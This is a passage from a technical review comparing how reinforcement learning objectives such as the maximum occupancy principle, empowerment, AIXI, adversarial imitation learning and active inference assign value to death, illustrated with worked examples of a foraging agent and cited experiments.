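H(A | s) is the entropy of the agent's choice in state s, and H(S′ | s, a) is the entropy of the next state after the agent chooses action a. The weight α is positive, β is zero or more, and there is no reward term.

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that entropy is the only measure of occupancy that meets a few conditions. The gain from a step must depend only on its probability, vary smoothly, and be larger for less probable steps. The expected gain from a two-step path must also equal the sum of the expected gains from its steps. The gain is logarithmic mainly because of this last condition, since the probability of a path is the product of its steps' probabilities and a logarithm turns products into sums. For example, a path with steps of probability 1/2 and 1/4 has probability 1/8, and ln 8 = ln 2 + ln 4.

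The theorem is about how to measure variety, and gives no reason why an agent should maximise it. It applies to the joint probability of actions and states, so it implies equal weights for both. The separate weights are a later generalisation, and most of the experiments set α = 1 for actions and β = 0 for states, so only the agent's own choices count. A positive β can attract an agent to places where its moves have random results, or lead it to give a pet more room to wander.

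Because entropy adds up over steps, the value obeys a Bellman equation:

V(s) = α H(A | s) + Σ π(a | s) q(s, a)

q(s, a) = β H(S′ | s, a) + γ Σ p(s′ | s, a) V(s′)

Here π(a | s) is the probability of choosing action a, and q(s, a) is what the action is worth apart from the entropy of the choice itself. For fixed values of q, the best policy makes each action's probability proportional to exp(q/α), a rule called softmax. Substituting that policy into the equation gives

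V*(s) = α ln Σ exp(q(s, a)/α)

where the sum runs over the available actions. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that this system of equations has exactly one solution, and that repeatedly updating the values finds it from any starting guess.

With β = 0, this is the entropy-regularised objective that Massiani and colleagues used for robustness, but with the task reward removed. Because there is no reward to weigh entropy against, the policy depends only on the ratio β/α, as Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues point out. Multiplying both weights by ten multiplies every value by ten but doesn't change the policy.

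### Why an absorbing state is worth zero

In MOP, an agent in an absorbing state has only one action, staying there. Neither its action nor its next state has any entropy, so the absorbing state is worth zero. No state can be worth less, because the entropy of a finite set of options is never negative. The agent therefore can't improve its score by dying, as it could under a reward of −D when far from its set point.

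The result depends on the modeller giving the dead agent only one action. Suppose the dead forager had two actions that did nothing. It could choose between them at random forever, and with γ = 0.9 the entropy would add up to ln 2/(1 − 0.9), or 6.93. Safe would then be worth only 6.54, and the forager would grab on about 43% of its visits to Edge. Massiani and colleagues' grid without a fence had the same flaw.

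MOP gives death a value of zero, but a living agent can score zero too. An agent walking forever round a circular corridor too narrow to turn around in scores zero because it has only one action at every step. A forager that always rests at Safe would never die, but it also scores zero because a policy with no variation has no entropy.

### The forager without a reward

To see how MOP treats the forager, ignore all the rewards in its table and give Dead a single action. Take α = 1, β = 0 and γ = 0.9. Sliding also has only one action and leads to Dead, so both are worth zero. The other two values satisfy

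V(Safe) = ln[exp(0.9 V(Safe)) + exp(0.9 V(Edge))]

V(Edge) = ln[exp(0.9 V(Safe)) + 1]

The 1 in the second equation is exp(0), the contribution of grabbing. Solving the equations gives the following values and policy.

| State | Value | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | 4.98 | rest 61%, work 39% |
| Edge | 4.49 | retreat 98.9%, grab 1.1% |
| Sliding | 0 | only one action |
| Dead | 0 | only one action |

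The forager has learned to be careful without any reward or penalty. Starting from Safe, it lives for 318 steps on average, compared with 7 if it chose actions by coin toss in every state and 3 if it maximised the original reward. It still grabs on about one in 89 visits to Edge, so it is certain to die eventually.

The forager sometimes grabs at Edge because always retreating would make its behaviour there completely predictable. Grabbing 1.1% of the time adds 0.061 of entropy and lowers expected future value by 0.050, for a net gain. A small enough risk is always worth taking, because entropy rises infinitely steeply as an action's probability increases from zero. Having the option to grab, even though it can kill the forager, raises the value of Safe from 4.95 to 4.98.

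The agent is more cautious the further it looks ahead. If it counted only the entropy of its present choice, it would grab half the time. If it also counted the next choice, it would grab 35% of the time, and with one more choice, 23%. Kiefer suggests that MOP agents come to behave as if they had goals in this way, because the long-term objective limits their tendency to maximise entropy at each step.

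The remaining risk under MOP can be made negligible. The odds against grabbing are exp(γ V(Safe)) to 1, so they grow exponentially with the value of staying alive, V(Safe). With γ = 0.99, that value is about 48, and the forager grabs on about 2 in every 10^21 visits. Because this probability isn't zero, MOP fails the strictest test of viability, which requires certain avoidance, but it may do well on expected lifetime. The agent's caution depends on how much variety it expects from the rest of its life, so an agent with few options left is less careful.

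### Variety at a matched lifetime

Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues tested MOP against what they call the R agent, which receives a reward of 1 for each step it is alive and 0 once it is dead. To make the R agent's behaviour less repetitive, they had it choose a random action on a fraction ε of its steps. In most comparisons they set ε so that both agents lived about equally long, then compared how varied their behaviour was.

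This is a reasonable way to study variety, but it can't show that MOP is better at surviving. In the environments small enough to solve exactly, an R agent with ε = 0 already has the longest possible discounted lifetime, so adding random actions can only reduce it.

The first environment has four connected rooms of 25 squares each, with food in the corner of each room furthest from its doorways. The agent can stay still or move in any of eight directions unless a wall blocks it. It can store up to 100 units of energy, uses one unit every step, and dies when it runs out. With food worth 10 units, the MOP agent visited all four rooms over runs of 50,000 steps. The R agent spent most of its time near one food source, while an agent that moved at random died before visiting much of the arena.

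When the MOP agent's energy was low, it headed for food with little or no variation. It also ate more often when its maximum energy was smaller, although eating is not part of its objective. This is good evidence that apparently goal-directed behaviour can come from entropy alone.

The contrast with the R agent is less informative. According to the paper's supplement, the R agent also received a reward for reaching food, one hundred-thousandth of the reward for living, to break ties between policies that survive equally well. This gave it a reason other than survival to stay near the food. The arena was also easy to survive in, since the R agent could act randomly on 45% of its steps and still live as long as the MOP agent.

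In the second, more dangerous environment, a mouse has a small home that a cat can't enter, but its only food is outside, beyond an obstacle. The cat's moves are random but biased towards the mouse. The mouse dies if it starves or the cat catches it. The MOP mouse often lured the cat around the obstacle, which left the food unguarded. It circled in both directions about equally often, while up to 90% of the R mouse's circuits were clockwise. The MOP mouse ran from the cat when it had plenty of energy, but risked being caught when it was close to starving. To live as long as the MOP mouse in a typical version of this task, the R mouse could take random actions on only 6% of its steps.

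An R mouse with one reliable strategy is as viable as a MOP mouse with two, as long as nothing changes. If something blocked the clockwise route, the second strategy might well save the MOP mouse's life. The experiments didn't include such changes, so whether MOP's variety makes an agent more robust is still unknown.

The third test uses a cart that moves along a short track with a pole hinged on top. The agent dies if the cart reaches either end or the pole tips more than 36 degrees. At each step, the agent can push the cart gently or hard in either direction, or do nothing. The MOP agent kept swinging the pole from side to side, which Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues compare to dancing. The R agent kept the pole almost upright, the position furthest from the fatal angles.

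In the main comparison, the R agent took no random actions, so the lifetimes were not matched. The supplement reports a version with matched lifetimes, in which the R agent still showed little variety. The paper describes some of MOP's behaviour as risky, such as letting the cart approach the ends of the track. If the only goal were to keep the cart alive for a long time, the R agent would be the better choice.

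The last environment, a simulated four-legged robot, is too complex to solve exactly, so the researchers trained neural networks with soft actor-critic, a standard algorithm for entropy-regularised learning. They set all the rewards to zero. The robot learned to stay upright and walk, and sometimes jumped or spun. The R agent, again matched for lifetime, travelled less far and spent long periods hardly moving.

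In a version with food, the robot started with 200 units of energy and lost one per step. The MOP agent went directly to the food, then made random trips away from it. It reached the food faster than the R agents, even though the researchers excluded one of the five R agents because it often failed to get there. These results suggest that MOP can work without an exact model of the world, although five trained agents of each kind is a small sample.

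A designer still has to decide which states count as death. For example, the robot's episode ends when its torso is too low or too high, even though a fallen robot can often still move its legs. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues acknowledge that absorbing states determine what a MOP agent avoids. So although MOP doesn't need a reward function, it needs much the same list of fatal states as the constraint approach.

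*Belief-Based Maximum Occupancy Principle and Active Inference* (Mylonas and Moreno-Bote, 2026) extends MOP to an agent that can't observe everything. The agent lives on a grid of 25 squares with food sources in two opposite corners, and can find out whether a source has food only by going there. It plans using its beliefs about the food as well as its position and energy. It can hold up to 30 units of energy, and its behaviour was varied when it had more than about 15 and much more direct when it had less. It switched because running out of energy would end its future choices, not because a parameter set the switching point.

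### Empowerment and its favourite places

Empowerment measures an agent's influence over its future. The n-step empowerment of a state is

Eₙ(s) = max I(Aⁿ ; Sₙ)

where Aⁿ is a sequence of n actions and Sₙ is the state at the end of it. I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action sequence reduces uncertainty about that state. The maximum is over all probability distributions on action sequences. If transitions are deterministic, this is simply the logarithm of the number of different states the agent can reach in exactly n steps. In an absorbing state every sequence has the same result, so empowerment is zero.

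The forager's one-step empowerment is ln 2 at Safe, which leads to Safe or Edge, and at Edge, which leads to Safe or Sliding. It is zero at Sliding and Dead. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' empowerment agent always moves to the available state with the highest empowerment. Such a forager would always retreat from Edge and live forever, so in this example it is safer than the MOP forager.

However, empowerment counts death as a reachable outcome like any other. In three steps, the forager can reach all four states from Edge, so its empowerment there is ln 4, and Dead is one of the four. The greedy forager survives because Sliding has zero empowerment. In a larger world, it might enter a region that offers many options for the next n steps but leads to certain death soon afterwards.

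Empowerment and MOP also differ in which options they count. A second button that does exactly the same thing as the first adds nothing to empowerment, but it increases MOP's action entropy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) gives an example in which an agent must choose a permanent mode for a machine. In one mode, the agent learns immediately whether an alarm will ever ring, but its buttons stop having an effect. In the other, it doesn't learn this, but the buttons still control a display. Empowerment is zero throughout the first mode, so an agent rewarded for empowerment always chooses the second. A MOP agent with β = 0 would have no preference, because it has the same buttons to press in both.

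When Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues put a greedy empowerment agent in the four rooms, it kept going back and forth between the middle of a room and the food. The middle is a good position because the agent can reach many squares from there in five steps. The agent returned to the food only when its energy was low. On the cart, the agent kept the pole close to upright. An upright pole is unstable, so small differences in the pushes lead to very different positions.

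Empowerment scores the states an agent *could* reach, and the agent gets no credit for going to any of them. Once it is in the best place nearby, every move lowers its score, so it stays until something such as hunger lowers the score there. MOP rewards variation in what the agent actually does, so the agent has a reason to keep moving.

The short horizon makes this worse. In Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, the food sources are eight moves apart, but the empowerment agent looked only five moves ahead and stayed near one source. An agent based on active inference also stayed mostly near one source, while the MOP agent travelled between the sources about 13 times per thousand steps. The researchers didn't try a longer horizon because five actions give 3,125 possible sequences of five moves but nearly ten million of ten.

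Empowerment does not add up over time the way entropy does in MOP, because the mutual information between a whole path of actions and a whole path of states is not the sum of the information at each step. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues show this with an agent whose first action leads at random to one of two states. In one state it then chooses between two actions, and in the other it always takes a third. The agent's second action therefore reveals which state it was in, so the two paths share ln 2 of information that the step-by-step sum leaves out, and this information comes from the agent's reaction to chance rather than its influence over the world.

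A designer could still define a different objective that treats each state's empowerment as an ordinary discounted reward, as Viteri and colleagues do in the alarm example. So the comparison between MOP and greedy empowerment partly reflects the difference between planning and not planning. Settling down is a defect only if the aim is varied behaviour. For survival, keeping a pole upright or staying close to food is often sensible.

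### Relative entropy and the number of actions

A small change to MOP's objective removes the agent's reason to survive. Many reinforcement learning methods use relative entropy, which measures how far a policy is from some default policy. Suppose the default chooses uniformly among the actions available in each state, and the agent is rewarded for staying close to it. If state s has |A(s)| actions, the reward for each step is

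H(A | s) − ln |A(s)|

This is never more than zero, and it equals zero when the agent also chooses uniformly. The optimal value is therefore zero in every state, including absorbing ones, and the agent is indifferent to death. The forager would choose uniformly at random in every state and survive 7 steps on average. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues ran such an agent in their four-room environment, and it died very quickly.

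An agent that maximises relative entropy behaves as variably as its situation allows, but it is indifferent to ending up with only one available action. The MOP paper presents this as a reason to use absolute entropy. This defence of MOP's formula works, because subtracting ln |A(s)| cancels the advantage of having more actions, which MOP is supposed to reward. But it also weakens the claim that survival follows from a preference for variable behaviour. The preference for survival comes from counting the available actions and treating death as a state with only one.

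Relative entropy can reproduce MOP if the default policy has the same number of actions in every state, including death. With two actions in the default, the forager's reward falls by ln 2 at every step, alive or dead, so all its values fall by 6.93 and its behaviour is the same as under MOP. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues doubt that this is justified, because the default would then include actions that the dead agent can't take.

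The harder problem for MOP is that the agent's behavior depends on what counts as one action. Suppose a programmer replaces the forager's "rest" with two actions, resting on its left side and resting on its right, which have the same effect. Safe is now worth about 8.95, and the chance of grabbing at Edge falls from 1.1% to about 0.03%. The forager also works less, on 18% of its steps at Safe instead of 39%. Empowerment does not change, because both ways of resting lead to the same state.

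The best reply is probably that the list of actions should match what a body can do in each state. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues connect the idea to affordances, the psychologist James Gibson's term for the actions an environment offers an animal. They don't explain how an agent would find out which actions it has, and even a complete list would not settle whether two similar movements are one action or two.

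With continuous actions, such as the force applied at a joint, the reward depends on the units. The entropy of a uniform choice from an interval of width w is ln w, which is negative when w is less than 1. If a joint's control runs from −1 to 1, choosing uniformly at random earns 0.69 per step. If the same control is rescaled to run from −0.25 to 0.25, the agent can earn at most −0.69 per step, and if death is still worth zero, it does best by dying at once. The guarantee that no state is worth less than death holds only for a finite set of actions, so the designer of a robot with continuous controls has to choose a scale on which being alive has positive value.

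### When MOP prefers noise to information

Viteri and colleagues raise a different objection, that maximising entropy can make an agent worse at learning about its world. They construct a five-state MDP in which the agent first chooses between two actions, READ and NOISE. READ leads to one of two states, depending on an unknown bit that is fixed in advance, so the agent learns the bit by seeing where it ends up. NOISE leads to one of two other states at random and reveals nothing. All four of these states are absorbing.

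Only the first step earns any entropy, so the discount factor makes no difference. With α = β = 1 and a probability p of choosing READ, the return is

H(p) + (1 − p) ln 2

H(p) is the entropy of the choice between the two actions, and ln 2 is the extra entropy from NOISE's random result. READ adds no extra entropy because its result is certain once the bit is fixed. The return is highest at p = 1/3, so the agent chooses NOISE twice as often as READ. Anyone inferring the bit from the agent's experience would have to guess in two cases out of three and would be wrong a third of the time overall, whereas they would never be wrong if the agent always chose READ.

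One possible reply is that MOP was never meant as a theory of learning. In its original formulation, the agent knows the transition probabilities, so it already knows the bit and gains nothing by reading it. MOP is also presented as distinct from theories of curiosity based on surprise or novelty, because what a MOP agent finds interesting doesn't depend on what it has already experienced.

Another reply is that the example depends on a positive β. With β = 0, as in most of the experiments, the agent chooses READ half the time. The belief-based version of MOP would do the same even with β = 1, since an agent that didn't know the bit would find the two results equally unpredictable. Both changes remove the preference for noise without making the agent prefer information.

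The example also doesn't show how information affects survival, because every choice leads to a state that MOP treats as death. Information would matter more if it could prolong the agent's life. Suppose the bit showed which of two doors led to food, and the wrong door led to starvation. An agent that planned using its beliefs would then expect more future entropy after READ than after NOISE, and the longer the life it could gain, the more often it would choose READ.

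## What value death should have in the agent's objective

Death has a value of zero both for a MOP agent, which carefully avoids it, and for the forager that maximises its original reward, which dies after three steps. A terminal value of zero is therefore a poor guide to how an agent will behave. Behaviour depends on whether dying is worth more or less than the life the agent would otherwise lead, and a designer can reverse that comparison without changing the terminal value.

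### Adding a constant to every living step

If the forager starts at Edge and every reward in its table is replaced with −1 for each step it takes while alive, living forever scores −1/(1 − 0.9) = −10. Grabbing scores −1.9, because the forager gets −1 at Edge, a discounted −0.9 at Sliding, and 0 once it is dead, so it should grab at once. If the reward is +1 instead, living forever scores 10 and grabbing scores 1.9, so it should live forever.

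More generally, suppose the designer adds a constant c to the reward for every living step and leaves the reward for being dead at zero. A life that lasts n more steps gains c(1 − γⁿ)/(1 − γ), and an endless life gains c/(1 − γ). The advantage of living forever over dying after n steps therefore changes by

cγⁿ/(1 − γ)

For the grab, n is 2 and the change is 8.1c. Under the original rewards, grabbing is worth 5.26 more than working and retreating, so adding about 0.65 to each living step is enough to keep the forager alive.

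Lowering the terminal value has the same effect. Adding c to the reward at every step, including the dead ones, would raise every policy's return by c/(1 − γ) and leave the forager's choice unchanged. Adding c only while the forager is alive is therefore equivalent to subtracting c at each dead step, which gives Dead a value of −c/(1 − γ), or −6.5 in this case. This matches the earlier penalty threshold of 5.85, because the forager received that penalty on the move into Dead, one step sooner, and 5.85/0.9 = 6.5.

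### Reward ranges in universal agents

Martin and colleagues found the same dependence on the sign of the rewards in AIXI, a theoretical agent that can learn any computable environment. Under their definition, death has a value of zero. They first consider a version of the agent that already knows its environment. If rewards are never negative and some action has a value above zero, this agent never takes an action that is certain to kill it immediately. If all rewards are negative, it takes such an action whenever one is available.

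This surprised them because adding a constant to all rewards normally makes no difference to such agents. Here it does, because the reward for death stays at zero while the other rewards shift. With rewards between 0 and 1, death is the worst possible outcome, and with rewards between −1 and 0 it is the best. They suggest that designers might exploit this, since an agent with negative rewards would have a reason to destroy itself once it became capable enough, instead of improving itself further. They add that a suicidal agent would also be a safety risk, and that giving it a relatively safe way to destroy itself is a hard design problem.

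Keeping rewards above zero is a weak safeguard, because the theorem covers only deaths that are certain and immediate. The forager's original rewards are never negative, but it still grabs because death comes one step later. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Wyeth and Hutter, 2025) gives an example showing that the theorem doesn't cover uncertain deaths either. At each step, an agent chooses between a safe action with a reward of 1 and a risky action with a reward of 2. Half the time, the risky action ends the interaction before the reward arrives. The weight on rewards starts at one half and halves with every step. Always choosing the safe action is worth 1, compared with 2/3 for always choosing the risky one.

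Subtracting 0.6 from both rewards leaves them positive, at 0.4 and 1.4, but playing safe is then worth 0.4 and taking the risk is worth about 0.47. The agent now prefers an even chance of death at every step. The two policies are equally good when the designer subtracts exactly 0.5.

Wyeth and Hutter also question Martin and colleagues' proposal that missing probability means death. AIXI's beliefs combine many hypotheses, some of which stop making predictions. The probability that goes missing as a result could equally represent ignorance about what happens next, and Wyeth and Hutter know of no strong argument that it tends to match the real chance of death.

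A designer who accepts the death interpretation has to assign a utility to every finite history, which is the value of dying after exactly that history. This is more flexible than a single terminal value. For example, a rescue robot's destruction could be penalized less after it has brought everyone out than before. Under the ignorance interpretation, Wyeth and Hutter compute expected utility with the Choquet integral, a way of averaging when probabilities are imprecise. For discounted rewards, they prove that this gives the standard value function. An agent can therefore behave as though death were worth zero even if its designer never meant the missing probability to represent death.

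### When the reward comes from demonstrations

Designers can also accidentally set the value of death. In adversarial imitation learning, an agent learns from an expert's demonstrations instead of a hand-written reward. A discriminator network estimates the probability D that a given action came from the expert, and the agent's reward increases with D. Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) point out in *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* that such methods usually implicitly give absorbing states a reward of zero. The formula that converts D into a reward then determines whether the agent benefits from ending the episode.

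In adversarial imitation learning, the reward is computed from the discriminator's output, D. One common formula, −log(1 − D), is never negative, so it acts as a bonus for staying alive. Another, log D, is never positive, so it encourages the agent to end the episode early. The sum of the two can have either sign, but early in training the discriminator easily recognises the agent's clumsy actions, so most rewards are negative and agents often learn to end the episode instead of imitating the expert.

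A survival bonus is harmful when the task is to finish quickly. In one example, the expert moves from a first state to a second and then to the goal. Under the first formula, the trained discriminator gives a reward of about 0.30 for the first move, 0.48 for the second, and almost nothing for returning to the first state. With γ = 0.99, copying the expert earns about 0.77. An agent that goes back once before finishing earns about 1.06, because it collects the reward for the first move twice.

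When survival is most of the task, the same bias can make a method look better than it is. Kostrikov and colleagues trained a Hopper agent with a discriminator that always returned 0.5, so every step earned the same positive reward. The agent saw no demonstrations but still scored about 1,000, which was roughly a third of the expert's score and higher than the score from behavioural cloning, which trains an agent to copy the expert's actions directly.

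One imitation learning method also learns the reward for the absorbing state. It adds an input that marks whether a state is absorbing, and includes absorbing states in the data from both the expert and the agent. If the learned reward there is r_abs per step, the last real transition is worth its own reward plus γr_abs/(1 − γ). Using this formula directly was much less stable than letting the algorithm estimate the value step by step. With the learned absorbing-state reward, a simulated robot arm quickly learned to imitate human demonstrations of tasks such as reaching for a block. With the first reward formula and no learned reward for absorbing states, it failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

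This method infers the value of an ending from what experts do. If experts finish at the goal, the discriminator learns that ending there is desirable. If the agent falls over but the experts never do, the discriminator learns to give falling a low score. The designer no longer has to choose the value of each ending, but the demonstrations must show which endings experts seek and which they avoid.

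### A consistent price for starvation

In active inference, the designer states preferences as probabilities, and these already imply a price for death. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote derive it for an agent that minimises expected free energy, the sum of expected departures from preferred states and expected ambiguity of observations. Let G⁺ be the free energy that the agent assigns to being dead. A dead agent stays dead, so each further step adds the same cost, −ln P(dead), where P(dead) is the preference for that state. The price therefore has to satisfy

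G⁺ = −ln P(dead) + γG⁺

and so

G⁺ = −ln P(dead)/(1 − γ)

The paper sets P(dead) to one in a million and γ to 0.99. Each step spent dead then carries a penalty of 13.8, and the total discounted penalty for death is about 1,382.

The equation also gives the preference implied by any other value assigned to death, P(dead) = exp(−G⁺(1 − γ)). Mylonas and Moreno-Bote interpret a preference of 1 as meaning that death is as preferred as any other state. The implied preferences are therefore weights relative to a living state, not probabilities that sum to one. They compared three values for death, using agents that chose actions with lower expected free energy more often. The inverse temperature, d, sets how strongly an agent favours the best action, and a low d makes its choices more random.

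| Price of death G⁺ | Implied preference for death | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | For d up to about 2.5, rates near-starvation above a full energy store |
| 100 | 0.37 | Avoids starvation, and varies its actions more when well fed |
| 1,382 | 0.000001 | Nearly deterministic when energy is low; lives far longer in a much smaller area |

If death carries no penalty, it is attractive to the agent because it stops the buildup of ambiguity, which the objective penalizes. Away from food, the agent's observations are uninformative, and each one adds ln 2, or 0.69, of ambiguity. One such observation at every step would total 69 over an endless life, and two would total 139. A death penalty of 100 is therefore modest, comparable to the ambiguity of a life spent wandering.

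At high values of d, the three penalties for dying led to almost the same behaviour. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote explain that such an agent considers only which action is best, and the penalty counts almost equally against every action. The agent also spends most of its time on food, where ambiguity is lowest, so it has little to gain from dying.

### Three agents on one grid

The main comparison of active inference, MOP and empowerment used the penalty of 100 for death, on the 25-square grid with two food sources. Each step uses one unit of energy, and finding food adds 15, up to the maximum of 30. At each step, a full source has a 20% chance of emptying and an empty one has a 20% chance of refilling.

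The active inference agent's lifespan depended heavily on d. At d = 0.5 it explored most of the grid and lived for 539 steps on average. At d = 10 it lived for 4,883 steps and spent 99.8% of its time on a single food source. It visited both sources in at least 80% of episodes up to d = 1, but this fell sharply to half at d = 1.6 and 5% at d = 2.5.

The MOP agent's lifespan was closest to that of the active inference agent at d = 0.8. The two agents also had similarly random policies but used the grid differently.

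| | MOP | Active inference, d = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Trips between food sources per 1,000 steps | 13.3 | 3.8 |
| Time on a food source | 26% | 41% |
| Time two or more steps from food | 42% | 22% |

The active inference agent made fewer trips than the MOP agent at every value of d. The empowerment agent did not need a value for death, since empowerment only measures how many outcomes the agent can bring about.

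Mylonas and Moreno-Bote conclude that MOP combines exploration with survival, whereas active inference trades one off against the other. The trip counts support the claim about exploration when lifespans are matched. They do not show that MOP survives better, because its lifespan was near the short end of the active inference agent's range and well below that of an agent that never left its food.

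The penalty of 100 for death also makes the comparison harder to interpret, because it is inconsistent with the preference of one in a million that the agent uses elsewhere. The agent's penalty is 13.8 on the step when it dies, as that preference requires, but only 1 on each later step, as though the preference were 0.37. Mylonas and Moreno-Bote chose 100 because it produced an agent that both survived and explored, and was therefore a more interesting rival to MOP than the extremely cautious agent produced by a penalty of 1,382.

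This choice probably favoured active inference on exploration and handicapped it on survival, at least at low d. The trade-off curve they compare with MOP also comes from varying d at a single penalty for death, whereas a designer could vary both. An agent with a low d and a high penalty might explore more for a given lifespan than any agent on that curve, but this is untested because they counted trips only at a penalty of 100. The results at high d are more secure, because the penalty hardly affected behaviour there.

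MOP has no adjustable death penalty, but an agent that dies still loses a definite amount of its objective. With five actions and γ = 0.99, the most discounted action entropy it could collect if it never died is ln 5/(1 − 0.99), or about 161. By dying, the agent loses whatever part of this it could realistically have expected to collect. The size of the loss depends on the number of actions and on γ, both of which the designer chose.

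### When active inference reduces to counting living steps

Under some conditions, the exact value assigned to death makes no difference. Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues prove that an agent minimising expected free energy can be equivalent to one that receives a reward of 1 for each step it is alive and 0 for each step it is dead. They assume that the agent fully observes its state, that its actions have deterministic results, and that it plans over an infinite discounted horizon. The agent must also prefer all living states equally and absorbing states less by a finite amount.

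Full observation removes the ambiguity term, and deterministic transitions remove the uncertainty about the next state. Each step therefore adds −ln q(s′) to the quantity the agent minimises, where q(s′) is the preference for the next state. This is the same as maximising a reward of ln q(s′). Since all living states have the same preference, the reward has only two values, the higher for living states and the lower for dead ones. Adding a constant to every step's reward and rescaling turns these values into 1 and 0 without changing the best policy.

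For example, if Safe, Edge and Sliding each have a preference of 0.3 and Dead has a preference of 0.1, the rewards are −1.20 for each living state and −2.30 for Dead. With γ = 0.9, a forager at Edge scores −12.0 if it lives forever and −21.9 if it grabs, so it does not grab. Adding 2.30 to each step's reward and dividing the result by 1.10 changes these scores to 10 and 1.

The proof requires the constant to apply to dead steps as well, so the agent must keep receiving a penalty while it is dead. If Dead had a terminal value of zero instead, grabbing would score only −3.3 and the forager would choose it. The same problem could arise on Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's grid, which has 750 living combinations of square and energy level. If a designer spread a true probability distribution evenly over them, each living step would have a reward of about −ln 750, or −6.6, and an endless life would score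 about −660. Death would then score higher than living if its penalty were 100, but not if it were the consistent value of 1,382.

The proof also helps explain why the size of the penalty for death matters only in some cases. If policies differ only in survival, any preference for life over death ranks them the same way, just as any positive penalty is enough for an agent with no task reward. The size matters once the agent can trade survival against something else, such as food, clearer observations or more random behaviour. The proof does not cover Mylonas and Moreno-Bote's agent because that agent cannot see distant food and does not know when a source will refill.

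Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues confirmed the equivalence on their simulated cart and pole. As they extended the active inference agent's planning horizon, its behaviour approached that of the survival-reward agent. In the four rooms, they gave the agent a very slight preference for the squares with food. It settled on a single food square, because in a deterministic world even a tiny difference determines the best action.

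### Explicit and implicit survival constraints

Alex Kiefer argues in *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* that active inference and MOP have more in common than their formulas suggest. Both favour variety within limits that keep the agent in existence. In active inference the limits are explicit, because the designer specifies which states the agent prefers and departures from them are penalized. In MOP the limits are implicit in the division of the world into an agent with actions and an environment without them.

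Kiefer also disputes a difference that Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues emphasise. They prove that minimising expected free energy leads to a deterministic policy, except for ties. Kiefer replies that fuller versions of active inference also maximise the policy's entropy. On this view, the main remaining difference is whether the survival constraint is explicit.

Kiefer's strongest argument is that death ought to attract a MOP agent unless the model separates agent from environment in advance. MOP's experiments represent death as a state with no entropy, but a real organism that dies breaks down and mixes with its surroundings, which increases entropy.

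The strength of this objection depends on which entropy the agent maximises. In most of MOP's experiments only the entropy of actions counts, and a decomposing body takes no actions, so its decay adds nothing. If state entropy also counts, the objection applies, but only to entropy that death itself creates. Changing weather adds the same amount whether the agent is alive or dead, so by the rule for constants it cannot affect the choice. A dead body that changed at random into one of two equally likely arrangements at every step would add ln 2 per step. With γ = 0.9 and equal weights on actions and states, this would give death a value of 6.93, the same as an endless life of free choices between two actions.

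A designer can avoid the problem by merging all the dead arrangements into one state, as MOP's experiments do in effect. This seems reasonable, since MOP is about the paths open to an agent and a corpse is no longer an agent. However, this choice supports Kiefer's view that the aversion to death comes from both the entropy objective and how the designer represents the agent.

### When entropy can be negative

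MOP's guarantee that no life is worth less than death fails for continuous actions, where a change of units can make the entropy negative. Even with fixed units, the entropy can be negative if the agent must act precisely to stay alive.

A four-legged robot like the one in Ramírez-Ruiz and colleagues' experiments has eight motors, each controlled by a number between −1 and 1. If it chooses every number uniformly at random, the entropy of its actions is 8 ln 2, or about 5.5 per step. If it has to keep each motor within a band of width 0.2 to avoid falling, the entropy is at most 8 ln 0.2, or about −12.9. A brief period like this may be worthwhile if more freedom follows. But if the robot always needed this much precision, living would be worth less than death, which is worth zero, and it would do better to fall over. This can't happen to a robot with a few discrete settings per motor, because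 the entropy of its actions is never below zero, even when only one setting is safe.

The trained robots evidently did not reach that point, since in one experiment they survived for almost all of their 1,000-step episodes. This suggests that living was worth more than zero with those controls and that body, but a task that needed finer control might give a different result.

One solution is to divide each motor's range into small intervals and compute the entropy of which interval the agent chooses. If the intervals have width 0.1, this adds about 8 ln 10, or 18.4, to the entropy of every living step. The reward for the robot that needs precision rises from -12.9 to 5.5 per step, while death is still worth zero. Halving the width adds another 5.5 per living step, which raises the value of an endless life by about 5,500 at the experiment's discount factor of 0.999. The designer's choice of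 width therefore determines how much the agent loses by dying, even though it changes nothing about the robot or its surroundings.

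## How far ahead a surviving agent must plan

The prospect of dying, however great the loss, affects an agent's decision only if the agent gives that loss some weight. Christov-Moore and colleagues expect the need to survive to produce this foresight. They argue that an agent that has to stay alive for a long time must predict the results of its actions over several timescales, which drives it to learn a rich causal model of itself and its surroundings.

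This argument claims that long survival requires foresight and that an agent with a survival objective will acquire it. The first claim is true only in some environments. Byl and Tedrake's rimless wheel lasts for about 643,600 steps without predicting anything, and a forager that rests at Safe lives forever. Christov-Moore and colleagues allow for this when they say that the model an agent needs depends on how complex and fast-changing its environment is. An agent needs foresight mainly when a mistake kills it only much later, so the second claim is best tested in such cases.

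### The delay between the mistake and the failure

The quantity that matters most is the number of steps between the last avoidable mistake and the failure. For the forager, the last avoidable mistake is the grab, and it dies after one step at Sliding. Suppose the slope is longer, so that it slides for k steps. It dies just as surely, but with γ = 0.9 a penalty p for dying has a weight of only 0.9ᵏ at the moment of the grab. Grabbing is worth 10 − 0.9ᵏp and retreating is worth 4.74, so the penalty has to be at least

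p = 5.26/0.9ᵏ

A bonus for each living step has the same problem, because the forager also collects the bonus while sliding. The bonus must be at least 0.526/0.9ᵏ⁺¹.

| Steps of sliding | Penalty needed for dying | Bonus needed per living step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5.85 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 15.1 | 1.68 |
| 50 | about 1,020 | about 113 |

The penalty theorem still guarantees that some finite penalty is enough for each length of slide. But a penalty of 1,020 is likely to make learning difficult when the largest reward is 10, and the designer has to know the length of the slide to choose the penalty.

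Raising the discount factor is a better solution here. From Edge, working and retreating forever is worth γ/(1 − γ²), which exceeds the 10 from grabbing the food once γ is above about 0.951. The forager then leaves the food alone without any penalty. This holds for a slide of any length, since the slide gives no reward. At γ = 0.95, slightly below the threshold, a penalty of only 3.3 is enough to deter the forager when the slide lasts fifty steps.

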